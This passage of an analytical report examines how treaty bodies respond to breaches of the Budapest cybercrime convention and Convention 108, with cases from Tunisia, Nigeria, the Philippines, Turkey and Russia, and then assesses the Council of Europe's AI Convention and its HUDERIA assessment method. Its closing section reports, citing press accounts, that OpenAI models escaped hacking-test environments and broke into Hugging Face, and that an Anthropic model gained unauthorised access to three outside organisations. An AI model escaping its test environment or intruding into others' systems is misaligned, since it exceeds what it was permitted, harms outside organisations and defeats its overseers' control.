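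Listing can also do harm that a questionnaire does not, because banks may cut off charities, migrants who send money home and small businesses that have done nothing wrong. Even this pressure has changed laws more than results. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to use them effectively.

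## Documented breaches and what followed

Governments seldom report their own abuses to a committee, so most of what outsiders know about breaches comes from courts, journalists and campaign groups. There is enough evidence to examine breaches in five countries. Tunisia, Nigeria and the Philippines have prosecuted critics under cybercrime laws. Turkey convicted a teacher largely because he had used a messaging app, and Russian police used facial recognition to find a man who had protested alone on the Moscow metro. These cases show that breaches happen and how the treaty bodies respond, but not how often breaches happen, because more evidence emerges where lawyers and reporters are free to collect it.

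Some parties to the two older conventions lack a law that the treaty requires, some have the law but never use it, and some use it for purposes that the treaty's safeguards forbid. The cybercrime committee has recorded many missing and unused laws, but hardly any misuse.

### Missing laws and unused ones

Spain had no data protection law for eight years after it ratified Convention 108, and no power to order the preservation of data for five years after it joined the Budapest Convention. It eventually closed both gaps with legislation and faced no consequences in the meantime.

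The T-CY has not treated such gaps evenly. In its 2024 review, it advised Australia and the four Parties that it marked only "partially in line" to consider extending their search powers to every offence that leaves electronic evidence. Yet it marked Australia fully "in line". It gave Cameroon the same mark, although Cameroon had told the committee that it was still revising its cybercrime law and that its data protection law was only a draft.

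Unused laws are harder to detect, because the statute looks the same whether or not anyone applies it. The committee's statements on contact points, the offices that must answer foreign police at any hour, illustrate the problem. The Council of Europe's *Report on the 30th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2024) says that every Party had a contact point and that "almost all" could respond quickly. The committee repeated this in December 2024 and June 2025. Its *Report on the 33rd Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2025) says that all of them could by November 2025. The slow offices may have improved, since C-PROC offers them training, or the committee may have softened its wording. The reports do not name the countries whose offices were slow.

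The committee suggested that a lack of experience or training might partly explain why authorities rarely or never use some search powers. Chayes and Chayes would agree. Their remedy of help and patience suits such failures, but it is less suitable for a government that often uses its cybercrime law against the wrong people.

### What the safeguards cover

Article 15 of the Budapest Convention requires each Party to protect human rights adequately and to respect proportionality, and it refers to the human rights treaties that the Party has joined. But it applies only to the powers in the convention, such as searching computers and intercepting messages, and does not limit which acts a state may treat as crimes. The convention's list of offences is a minimum, so a parliament can copy the articles on hacking and fraud, add a ban on "false news", and still say the law is based on the convention.

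Article 14 extends the convention's powers to any offence committed by computer and to electronic evidence of any offence. A prosecutor can therefore use them to find out who wrote an anonymous post, subject to the safeguards in Article 15. If the offence itself violates freedom of expression, it is hard to see how the search could be proportionate. The committee's reviews have not addressed this argument, and the convention gives no court automatic jurisdiction to decide it.

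### Tunisia

Tunisia's President Kais Saied issued Decree-Law 54 in September 2022, after dissolving parliament. According to Access Now, a digital rights organisation, Article 24 is vague and overly broad, and punishes sharing false or defamatory content with five to ten years in prison. The decree also creates investigative powers of the kind that Article 15 of the convention covers. According to *Tunisia*, an account of the campaign to repeal the decree, its Articles 9 and 10 allow the authorities to intercept communications and obtain personal data without sufficient judicial safeguards, which puts journalists' sources at risk.

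The Council of Europe had public warning of these problems before Tunisia joined the Budapest Convention. *Tunisia* (January 2023), a legal analysis by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, compared the decree with the convention. In February 2024, Tunisia's parliament approved accession just as the country's invitation was expiring, and the government asked for thirty more days.

On 21 February 2024, the ministers' deputies agreed to move Tunisia's deadline to 8 March so that it could finish its paperwork (Council of Europe, *Request by Tunisia for an extension of thirty days*, 2024). The old deadline, thirty days earlier, had passed two weeks before the deputies met, so they could have refused without finding that Tunisia had broken any rule. Their decision does not mention the decree. The Tunisian consul general handed over the accession document on 8 March, the last day allowed,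 according to Digital Watch's *Tunisia becomes the 70th party to Convention on Cybercrime*.

Two months later, Tunisian police arrested six journalists in four days. IPI, an international press freedom group, reports that officers raided the bar association in Tunis on 11 May to arrest Sonia Dahmani, a lawyer and broadcaster who had made a sarcastic remark about the state of the country. They arrested two radio hosts, Borhen Bssais and Mourad Zghidi, the same day, and a court sentenced both to a year in prison. The convention took effect for Tunisia only on 1 July, so these arrests were not strictly breaches of it. But at least five journalists were in prison on 1 December, the most in Tunisia since the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) began counting in 1992. CPJ's *Tunisia uses new cybercrime law to jail record number of journalists* (2025) calls the decree the government's main tool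 against the media.

The T-CY met in June 2024, five weeks after the raid on the bar association, and welcomed Tunisia's accession. Tunisia, the Party with the best-documented misuse of its cybercrime law, answered only part of the questionnaire on computer searches that September, so it was the only Party in the review to get no marks.

The convention has given the decree's opponents something to cite. Access Now announced a 2025 discussion of a proposal to amend the decree and of how to align it with the Budapest Convention and the UN's cybercrime treaty. Simmons would expect campaigners to use a treaty this way, but her theory also predicts little success where courts and parliament cannot restrain the president. Tunisia released Dahmani in late November 2025, at about the time the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling for her release. CPJ's *Beyond Decree 54* (May 2026) reported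 that Saied still relied on the decree to criminalise critical speech.

### Nigeria

Section 24 of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act of 2015 set a prison term of up to three years for sending online messages that were "grossly offensive", or that were false and meant to cause annoyance, insult or needless anxiety. Police used it against journalists and bloggers. Because Nigeria belongs to the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), Nigerian organisations could challenge the section in the ECOWAS court, which hears human rights complaints directly.

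The court first ruled on 10 July 2020, in *Laws and Rights Awareness Initiatives v. Federal Republic of Nigeria* (2022), ordering Nigeria to repeal or amend the section. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, it held the state liable for adopting the section and dismissed the other claims about freedom of expression for lack of evidence. It so condemned the wording of the law but made no finding about particular arrests. The Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project (SERAP) then brought its own case. On 25 March 2022 the court again ordered Nigeria to change the section, according to The Record's *ECOWAS Court orders Nigeria to amend Cybercrime Law*. SERAP published the judgment as *CTC of Judgment by ECOWAS Court Prohibiting Prosecution for ‘Cyberstalking’*.

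Nigeria joined the Budapest Convention that July without having changed section 24 or complied with two judgments against it. An applicant has to show that its law contains what the convention requires, but nothing obliges it to repeal provisions that a human rights court has condemned.

Parliament amended the section in February 2024, more than three and a half years after the first ruling. The new text drops messages that merely offend or annoy. It covers only pornographic messages and messages that the sender knows to be false and sends to cause a breakdown of law and order or to threaten life. The amendment follows the court's objections closely enough to suggest that the rulings influenced it, but arrests continued. In May 2024 police detained Daniel Ojukwu, an investigative reporter who had written about the misuse of public money, for more than a week on allegations under the act.

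The T-CY marked Nigeria "in line" on safeguards that December. Its entry repeats the government's statement that search procedures under Nigerian law, including the Cybercrimes Act, take "the utmost account" of fundamental rights. It does not mention the ECOWAS judgments, which concerned an offence and so fell outside the committee's questions. In June 2024 the head of the cybercrime prosecution unit in Nigeria's justice ministry was a member of the Bureau, the group that drafted the assessments. Nothing suggests that she influenced her country's mark, but in a court her two roles would be a conflict of interest.

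Some other Parties to the convention have been blunter outside the committee. In mid-2025 the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Finnish and Norwegian missions in Nigeria jointly criticised the act's use against journalists and critics.

### The Philippines

The Philippines passed its cybercrime act in 2012 and joined the convention in 2018. The act contains the convention's offences and adds online libel, with a heavier penalty than for libel in print. A year before the act passed, the UN Human Rights Committee found that the country had violated freedom of expression by imprisoning a radio broadcaster for libel.

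In 2014 the country's Supreme Court upheld online libel for the original author of a text. It also struck down the act's provisions that let the police collect traffic data in real time without a warrant and let the justice department block content without a court order. Both provisions were failures of the kind that Article 15 addresses, and the court corrected them under the national constitution four years before the convention applied.

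The best-known libel case came after accession. In June 2020 a Manila court convicted Maria Ressa, founder of the news site Rappler, and a former colleague over an article the site had published four months before the act became law. Prosecutors argued that correcting a misspelt word in 2014 amounted to publishing the article again. An appeal court upheld the convictions in July 2022, and Ressa took the case to the Supreme Court.

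In 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider withdrawing the Philippines' trade preferences, which depend on respect for human rights treaties, but the Commission left them in place. In 2023 the Philippine Supreme Court ruled that judges could fine people for online libel instead of imprisoning them, but online libel remains a crime. The T-CY marked the Philippines "in line" on safeguards because a court must issue the warrants for searching computers. That is accurate, but the warrant requirement doesn't protect someone prosecuted for a published article, which anyone can read without a warrant.

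### Marks and judgments side by side

The committee did not mark any Party down on safeguards. It explained in its report that it aimed to find out whether conditions and safeguards applied to the search powers, "not to assess in detail those safeguards or the lack thereof". A few Parties had at first replied that they had none, and only some of them later clarified their answers.

The rulings below concern states that received the full mark on safeguards in December 2024. Only the first two concern the duty that the committee reviewed.

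| State | Ruling | What it condemned | Relation to Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | European Court of Human Rights, *Saber* (2020) | No clear rules to protect messages with lawyers when police searched a seized phone | The same duty |
| Estonia | European Court of Human Rights, *Särgava* (2021) | Too little protection for a lawyer's confidential files on a seized laptop and phone | The same duty |
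| Turkey | European Court of Human Rights, *Yalçınkaya* (2023) | Almost automatic conviction for using an app, on data the defence could not test | Overlaps, since it concerns electronic evidence, but the duties are fair trial and no punishment without law |
| Nigeria | ECOWAS Court (2020 and 2022) | A vague offence of sending offensive or annoying messages | A different duty, because it concerns an offence |
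| Philippines | UN Human Rights Committee (2011) | Prison for libel | A different duty, and a ruling older than the cybercrime act |

According to Norway's entry in the committee's review, the European Convention on Human Rights applies in Norway and Norwegian courts apply it. The entry does not mention *Saber*. Norway and Estonia had time to change their rules before the review, so their marks may have been right by then, but the entries do not show whether the committee checked. Both countries are among the most law-abiding Parties. Their failures are on record partly because citizens can take their government to an independent court and expect it to respond, so a list of judgments would not reliably identify the worst offenders.

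The Turkish case was far more serious. In 2017 a Turkish court sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, to more than six years in prison for belonging to the movement that Turkey blames for the attempted coup of 2016. The decisive evidence was his use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Turkish courts treated use of the app as practically sufficient proof of membership. The intelligence agency had obtained the data from the app's server, and the defence never got the raw data to check. In September 2023 the European Court's Grand Chamber found that Turkey had violated his right to a fair trial, his freedom of association and the ban on punishment without law. About 8,500 similar complaints were pending.

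According to the committee's entry for Turkey, prosecutors must stop officers from exceeding their duties during searches and obtain a court's warrant or later approval, and suspects can appeal. These safeguards could all be in place without protecting Yalçınkaya, because the agency that collected the data was not a police force carrying out an ordinary search, and he was harmed by how courts then used the data. A review limited to the rules for searching computers would have missed the problem.

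The European Court's judgments bind Turkey, and the Committee of Ministers supervises whether it carries them out. But a Turkish court retried Yalçınkaya in September 2024 and convicted him again. In July 2025 the European Court found the same violations of the right to a fair trial and the ban on punishment without law in 239 more people's cases. Binding judgments and supervision had still not changed how Turkish courts treated the app.

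### Russia, a Party the Council had expelled

Convention 108 has produced fewer documented cases because it gives its committee no power to review members and individuals no way to complain. The clearest evidence about Russia comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled on the same kind of conduct under a different treaty.

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. The police found photographs of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of his demonstration. In July 2023 the European Court concluded that the police had used facial recognition and that Russia had violated his right to private life and his freedom of expression.

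Under Convention 108, a state may set aside the extra safeguards for data on political opinions only where this is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court applied the same test under the European Convention on Human Rights and found that Russia's use of facial recognition on Glukhin, a peaceful protester, failed it. Russia's treatment of him would therefore almost certainly fail under Convention 108 too, though no body has the authority to rule on that.

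In January 2021, the data protection committee published guidelines on facial recognition that apply to all Parties, without accusing any of them of a breach. The Council's strongest measure was expelling Russia in March 2022, which it did over the invasion of Ukraine, not data protection. Three months later, Russia passed a law refusing to carry out the European Court's subsequent judgments. Russia nevertheless remained bound by Convention 108, and the Committee of Ministers left the terms of Russia's participation in treaties open to non-members to be decided treaty by treaty.

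After its expulsion, Russia was still bound by the convention, which has no court, but Russian complaints could no longer go to the court that had been able to hear them. Someone whom the Moscow police tracked in the same way today would still formally have rights under the convention, but no Council of Europe treaty would let them claim those rights outside Russia.

### A sentence that names no state

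The T-CY addressed laws that restrict speech at three successive plenaries. In June 2024 it stated that criminal provisions restricting freedom of expression, including those in cybercrime laws, "must meet human rights and rule of law requirements". The Council of Europe's *Report on the 31st Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2024) and *Report on the 32nd Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2025) repeat that sentence word for word. Each time, it comes in the part of the report that thanks Parties for their information, and Tunisia, Nigeria and the Philippines are among the countries thanked.

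The sentence does not appear in the decisions of November 2025 or June 2026, but the Council of Europe's *33rd T-CY Plenary adopts Workplan 2026–2027* (2025) lists challenges to freedom of expression under cybercrime laws among the emerging issues that the committee intends to tackle, alongside scam centres and election interference. Including the subject in the workplan could lead to more than repeating the sentence did, such as a guidance note explaining when a speech offence is incompatible with the convention. But the project funding that supports the committee runs out by January 2027, halfway through the workplan.

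Committees of governments often criticise indirectly, and there were reasons to do so here. Accusing Tunisia in public might have ended its cooperation on fraud and child abuse cases, which also have victims. The committee members are mostly prosecutors and justice officials, who have neither the mandate nor the evidence to try a foreign government. Jawboning, as Chayes and Chayes describe it, depends on asking a particular government to explain a particular act. That can happen in private, and the plenaries are closed, but nothing in the published decisions shows that anyone did it.

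In its five plenary reports from June 2024 to June 2026, the committee never names a Party for misusing its cybercrime law. Its 2024 conclusions single out only Tunisia, for an incomplete questionnaire. The committee has not suspended any Party, because the treaty gives it no power to do so. It is harder to establish whether a Party has ever blocked an applicant, because governments consult one another before the Council issues an invitation, and the Council's public lists of invitations and accessions would not show a request that a government had stopped. The Council of Europe had the committee discuss criteria for accession in 2011 and 2012, but those criteria did not keep out Nigeria or Tunisia.

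The committee hears little from the people these laws affect. In June 2024 it decided to hold meetings with civil society, companies and others. Its reports describe the first two, in December 2024 and November 2025, as exchanges with industry and service providers. The report on the third, in June 2026, mentions civil society groups, and that meeting was about how to carry out the Second Additional Protocol.

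### Who put pressure on the governments

Courts had the most visible, though uneven, effect on the law. The ECOWAS Court's rulings preceded Nigeria's amendment, and the Philippine Supreme Court removed two powers and softened one penalty. The European Court has not changed how Turkey handles the ByLock cases, and Russia stopped complying with its judgments altogether. In March 2025 Tunisia withdrew the right of its citizens and of campaign groups to bring cases directly to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. None of these courts was applying the Budapest Convention or Convention 108.

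The Council of Europe has human rights bodies that do name states, but they cover only its members. Its Commissioner for Human Rights, Michael O'Flaherty, visited Turkey in December 2025 and published his findings in the *Memorandum following the Commissioner’s visit to Türkiye* (2026). According to Bianet's *Council of Europe report urges legal reforms in Turkey*, he found structural problems in the penal code, the anti-terror law and the internet legislation, and called for changes to bring them into line with the European Convention on Human Rights. He could not have written such a report on Tunisia, Nigeria or the Philippines, which joined the Budapest Convention but are not members of the Council. Because the Council opened that convention to non-members, it now has 39 Parties whose citizens cannot turn to the Commissioner or the European Court.

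Journalists and campaign groups established most of the facts in the three speech cases, and without them no one would notice the committee's silence. They can embarrass a government that cares about its reputation abroad. Saied's government evidently did not care enough, as Guzman's theory predicts for a state that others already expect to break its promises on free speech.

Donors could do more, but they have mostly put other interests first. In July 2023, ten months after Decree-Law 54, the EU offered Tunisia €150 million in budget support and €105 million for managing migration. The EU also pays for most of C-PROC's work, so it could have made help with cybercrime conditional on the repeal of Article 24 of the decree. When Tunisia needed the Council of Europe to extend its deadline, nobody asked for much in return.

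The convention gives the other Parties one way to resist. They may refuse to help with an offence they consider political, or where helping would harm their essential interests. If Tunisian prosecutors asked France for the address of someone who had mocked Tunisia's president online, French officials could decline on those grounds, and for some measures also because the act is not a crime in France. Such refusals may well protect people, particularly critics who live abroad or use foreign services. But governments do not publish them, so nobody outside the ministries concerned can tell how often Parties refuse such requests, if at all.

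## What the AI Convention requires and who checks it

A committee can find a state in breach only where the treaty defines a duty clearly enough for the state to fail it. The Budapest Convention's list of offences is clear enough, but its article on safeguards, under which the T-CY marked no state down, barely is. Most of the AI Convention is closer to the safeguards article. Its provisions typically require each Party to "adopt or maintain" measures that serve a broad aim, such as accountability, and let the Party choose the measures. The duties that outsiders could check most easily are procedural, such as submitting a report within two years.

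### Which uses of AI the convention covers

Article 2 uses the definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes chatbots and programs that have learned to rank job applicants, but not software that only executes rules written by people.

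The convention covers activities involving AI systems, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 3(1)(a) requires each Party to apply the whole convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. If an immigration ministry hires a firm to screen visa applications with AI, the convention covers the firm's work as fully as the ministry's own.

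Article 3 excludes three areas. One is national security: a Party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided they respect international law. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) said that the convention still covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, and that it covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. But the convention does not define national security, and no body can review a government's claim to be protecting it. If Turkey were a Party and its intelligence agency used AI to identify users of an app like ByLock, Turkey could keep that step outside the convention, though probably not the trials that followed.

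The convention does not cover national defence, an exclusion the drafters took from the Council's founding statute. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights, as trying out a face-matching program on passers-by presumably would. The drafters intended systems to comply "in principle" once released, including in how they were designed.

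Civil society groups urged negotiators not to exempt national security. The drafters answered that human rights treaties already bind states in that field. This is a good answer for the Council's 46 members, whose residents can complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but a weaker one for the United States, Japan and Israel, which have signed the AI Convention but do not accept the jurisdiction of any international human rights court.

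### The dispute over private companies

The main dispute in the drafting was over whether to cover companies. According to press reports at the time, the United States, supported by allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted firm duties only for public authorities. The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies too, as the EU's AI Act does.

Under Article 3(1)(b), the compromise on private companies, each Party must "address risks and impacts" from companies' use and development of AI in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It must also declare whether it will do so by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The drafters explained that this duty binds every Party but does not necessarily require new legislation, and that voluntary measures may count. A government could therefore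 cite a code of conduct that the companies wrote themselves.

CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". CAIDP, an advocacy group that had observed the negotiations, warned of a significant loophole. The criticism came too late to change the text, because the draft in PACE's file already contained the two-part scope that the ministers adopted in May 2024.

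The drafters said they expect Parties that choose "other appropriate measures" to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves, but the text does not oblige them to. A Party can also scale back its approach, because it can amend its declaration at any time. The AI Convention has no equivalent of the Budapest Convention's rule against widening a reservation.

Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that negotiating the treaty inside the Council of Europe shaped how it treats both public authorities and companies. The Council's human rights treaties bind states, and the European Convention on Human Rights already obliges its members to protect people from some abuses by private companies. Under Article 3, no Party may use its choice of how to address private companies to weaken such obligations. A Council member that chooses "other appropriate measures"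 therefore has less freedom than a non-member that does the same.

### Three declarations so far

Three signatories have announced their choice, and the other 18 can wait until they ratify to announce theirs. The Dutch register's entry for the Council of Europe convention includes the full text of the declarations.

Norway declared when it signed that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private companies. Its declaration is one sentence long and names no law. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and plans to bring the AI Act into its own law, so its companies will probably face much the same rules as companies in the EU.

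Ukraine declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" but named none, and the declaration is almost entirely in the treaty's own words. Unless Ukraine volunteers the information, other Parties would have to wait for its first report to learn which measures it means. Ukraine also excluded Russian-occupied territory until it regains control there.

The EU's declaration is the most informative because it names the law, the AI Act, through which the EU will apply the principles and obligations to companies. Other EU laws may contribute. The declaration covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. It does not mention companies that develop systems in the EU and supply them only to customers elsewhere.

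Norway and the EU have made the firmer promise, but either could switch to Ukraine's by writing to the Secretary General. Outsiders will learn more from the laws and practices behind each declaration than from the option a government chose.

### Principles of different strength

Articles 4 to 13 contain the general obligations and principles, and a few later articles add to them. The verbs in the Council of Europe text vary a good deal in strength:

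| What a Party must do | Subject |
|---|---|
| Adopt or maintain measures "to ensure" a result | Respect for human rights (Article 4), transparency and oversight, including the labelling of AI-generated content (8), accountability (9), privacy (11) |
| Adopt or maintain measures that "seek to ensure" a result, or similar | Protection of democratic institutions (5), equality (10), telling people that they are dealing with a machine (15) |
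| "Promote", "encourage" or consider something | Reliability (12), supervised environments for testing (13), digital skills (20) |

The obligation on reliability is among the Convention's weakest, although the drafters meant the term to include safety, security and accuracy. Article 12 requires each Party to take measures to promote reliability only "as appropriate".

Even the strongest duties leave states a wide choice of means. The drafters accept administrative guidance, circulars and court decisions as measures, as well as statutes. They did not intend any article to create new human rights, and they describe the convention as helping states apply their existing human rights obligations to AI. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's Secretary General, made a stronger claim when the ministers adopted the text, saying it "will ensure that Artificial Intelligence upholds people's rights",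 as quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, objected to this generality in March 2024, as the negotiators met for the last time. The Supervisor, whose representatives were part of the Commission's delegation to the negotiations, warned that such general and largely declaratory provisions would lead states to apply the treaty differently, which would reduce legal certainty. The drafters say they kept the principles general on purpose, so that governments could apply them flexibly as the technology changed.

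Both are right about the text. A treaty that listed particular AI techniques in 2024 would already look dated. But the Budapest Convention also had to last, and its drafters achieved this by describing acts, such as breaking into a computer, without naming the tools used.

### Two comparisons with the older treaties

Article 2 of the Budapest Convention requires each Party to make it a crime to access a computer system intentionally and without right. A reviewer can check compliance by looking for this offence in the Party's penal code. Lawyers may disagree about unusual cases, as Supan's study of denial-of-service laws showed, but a country with no such offence clearly does not comply.

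Article 9 of the AI Convention requires measures "to ensure accountability and responsibility" for the harm that AI does to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Any state with working courts could report some measures of this kind, such as the right to sue for negligence, ministry guidance or an industry code. A reviewer may think them inadequate, but Article 9 gives no standard by which to reject them.

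The second comparison concerns a person's rights. Under Article 8 of Convention 108, anyone can find out, without excessive delay or expense, whether a file holds data about them, and can obtain the data in intelligible form. A breach is easy to recognise, as when the Spaniard who wrote to the authorities in 1986 received no answer.

The closest equivalent is Article 14 of the AI Convention, on remedies. If a woman's claim for housing benefit fails after an AI system scores it, her government must ensure that officials document relevant information about the system and give it to the bodies authorised to see it and, "where appropriate and applicable", to her. The information must be enough for her to contest the decision, and she must have an effective way to complain to an authority.

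She has these rights only if the system can significantly affect human rights and the authority's decision was made or "substantially informed" by the use of the system. The drafters left each Party to decide what counts as a significant effect and as substantially informing a decision. Her government owes her a remedy only to the extent that its other international obligations already require one. Article 14 is still the most specific of the articles that protect individuals, so if she had no authority to complain to, a reviewer could say that her government had failed to comply with it.

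Vague treaty wording can become more specific over time. Convention 108 requires companies to obtain data "fairly", and regulators and courts have spent decades working out what that means. Much of the AI Convention is no vaguer than this. According to its preamble, it may also be supplemented by further instruments on specific issues. But the Council of Europe took 20 years to add a requirement for an independent regulator to Convention 108.

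### Assessing risks and considering bans

Article 16 is more detailed than the principles. Each Party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must consider how severe and probable the harm is, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of the people affected and require testing before first use and after significant changes. According to the drafters, testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system.

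A reviewer could turn this list into questions and ask to see an example of each document. But the drafters allow a Party to limit such assessments to categories of systems it defines in advance. Two governments could therefore both comply even if one required assessments for every system used in policing and the other for almost none.

The fourth paragraph requires a Party that considers some use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law to assess whether to ban it, suspend it or respond in some other way. The Party does not have to act on the assessment, and a government that considers no use of AI incompatible has nothing to assess. The drafters confirmed that each Party decides both what is incompatible and what to do about it. They added that bans should be reserved for unacceptable risks and come with a review procedure, so that a government can lift them if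 the risk falls.

In 2022, the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for the treaty itself to prohibit certain uses, such as social scoring. The AI Act does list prohibited practices, and prosecutors or regulators can compare a company's conduct with that list. Article 16(4) could still help in countries without such a list. If the Parties had to report which uses they had considered banning and why they had decided against it, campaigners could challenge those reports.

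### Who would check

Every Party would have a seat in the Conference of the Parties, which could recommend how to interpret the convention, hold public hearings and propose amendments. Its recommendations would not be binding, but the drafters expect the Parties to take them into account in good faith.

Each Party must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and private companies. This treaty duty is firmer than the duty to answer the T-CY's questionnaires, which comes from the committee's own rules. A state that never reported under the AI Convention would clearly breach Article 24. Funding also looks more secure. The Council's ordinary budget covers its members' share of the costs and Article 23 obliges non-member Parties to contribute, whereas the T-CY relies on voluntary payments.

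The convention gives the Conference no explicit power to grade a Party, send experts to visit it or question it about a particular case. It also does not require Parties' reports to be public or set how often Parties must report after the first time. The Conference settles such matters in its rules of procedure, which it must adopt by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. A single Party could therefore block a demanding procedure by continuing to object. If the convention took effect in April 2027, the earliest date still possible, the first reports would be due by April 2029.

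National bodies would handle day-to-day supervision, which may be the part of the convention with the most practical effect. Article 26 requires each Party to establish or designate at least one mechanism to oversee compliance. This can be an existing body, such as a data protection regulator, but it must be independent and impartial and have the powers, expertise and resources it needs.

The drafters' comments weaken the requirement somewhat by allowing oversight within government departments, provided there is enough distance from those who build or use the systems. An arrangement like Mexico's, where a ministry took over the data protection regulator's work, might therefore satisfy Article 26. The national bodies also oversee the convention's obligations only "as given effect by the Parties", so if a country chose weak measures, its regulator would check compliance only with those.

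### What ratification adds for the EU

The EU did not need a new law to ratify the convention. Under the draft decision in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), it was to implement the convention exclusively through existing EU law, mainly the AI Act. According to European Interest's account of the European Parliament's vote, the convention sets a global baseline and EU law sets a higher standard. Article 27 of the convention lets EU members keep applying EU rules among themselves.

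Ratification adds a legal constraint in principle. Agreements the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states and take precedence over ordinary EU legislation. If a later Parliament repealed most of the AI Act and put nothing in its place, the EU could violate the convention. But the EU's Court of Justice will strike down a law for breaching an international agreement only if the relevant provision of the agreement is unconditional and sufficiently precise, and a duty to "adopt or maintain measures" would probably fail that test.

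The EU has already delayed part of the law it named, the AI Act. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims, require risk management, documentation and human oversight, which makes them the EU's closest counterpart to Article 16. They were due to apply from August 2026. In 2026, the year it ratified the convention, the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

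If the convention took effect in April 2027, Article 16 would bind the EU for eight months before the first of these rules applied. That would probably not be a breach, because Article 16 leaves the choice of measures open and the EU already has some in place. The GDPR requires companies and authorities to assess the impact of risky uses of personal data, and the AI Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The EU's first report would also be due after both new dates. Other governments therefore cannot rely on the convention to prevent a further delay.

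The EU mostly gains influence by ratifying. It gets a seat in the Conference, where it could argue for interpretations close to the AI Act, and it can ask other states to follow its example. In return, it has to explain its own record to governments outside the EU, which the AI Act does not require.

### A committee and a method before the treaty takes effect

The Conference cannot exist until the convention is in force. According to the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) acts as the convention's "custodian" until the Conference is established. This mainly means following and promoting signatures and ratifications. CDNET began work on 1 January 2026. Its mandate runs to the end of 2027 and provides for two plenary meetings a year.

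At its first plenary in April 2026, CDNET elected Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain as chair and Thomas Schneider of Switzerland as vice-chair. Of the nine Bureau members, only the Swiss and the British come from states that have signed the convention themselves. Six come from EU countries and one from Turkey, which has not signed. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) mentions nearly a hundred events and other activities to promote the convention in the preceding months. Moldova, Canada and Israel told the meeting they were working to speed up ratification.

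CDNET is more open to outsiders than the T-CY. It admitted 34 organisations as observers, including human rights bodies, trade unions, business groups and the main technical standards organisations. But governments can still contest admissions. Turkey objected to the International Network Against Cyber Hate. The Netherlands had the matter reopened, but the committee could not agree whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers and postponed its decision until June.

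Most of CDNET's technical work concerns HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing the impact of an AI system on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee that drafted the convention adopted the method in November 2024. If a city wanted software to flag suspected benefit fraud, officials using HUDERIA would first analyse the context, asking for example who might suffer from a false accusation and whether the training data came from biased investigations, and decide whether to proceed. They would then consult the people affected, estimate how grave, widespread, reversible and probable each harm is, and plan how to prevent or repair it. They would repeat the exercise as the system or its use changed.

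The Council is turning this outline into practical tools. The Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025) records the adoption of the first, a set of structured questions for analysing the context. Guidance on consulting affected people and on dividing responsibilities within a project is due by the end of 2026. CDNET planned to have the text on responsibilities ready for adoption at its second plenary, on 21 to 23 October. Guidelines on public procurement, a report on how HUDERIA fits with other standards, and documentation templates are due by the end of 2027.

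HUDERIA may influence states that never join the convention. South Korea and Egypt, neither of which took part in the drafting, told CDNET in April that they wanted to align their national approaches with international models such as HUDERIA, and both asked to become observers. The Budapest Convention's text spread beyond its members in much the same way, but parliaments could copy its offences straight into a penal code. HUDERIA is an assessment method, so it has an effect only if officials carry it out honestly. There is little evidence yet of how they use it, and CDNET is to set up an online platform by June 2027 to collect examples.

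The detailed questions are therefore in HUDERIA, which is not binding, and the treaty itself has few details. The Conference could base its reporting format on HUDERIA and ask each Party which systems it had assessed, whom it had consulted and what it had changed as a result. This would not require an amendment, which every Party would have to accept, but governments would have to agree, within a year of the treaty's entry into force, to questions that some of them would find hard to answer.

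## What the precedents imply for frontier AI

The Council designed HUDERIA for decisions such as a city's purchase of fraud-detection software. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, raises problems the method was not built for. A few companies make these models, and some of the most serious incidents so far happened before a model was on sale. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from environments where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The same summer an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

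### What oversight would need from states

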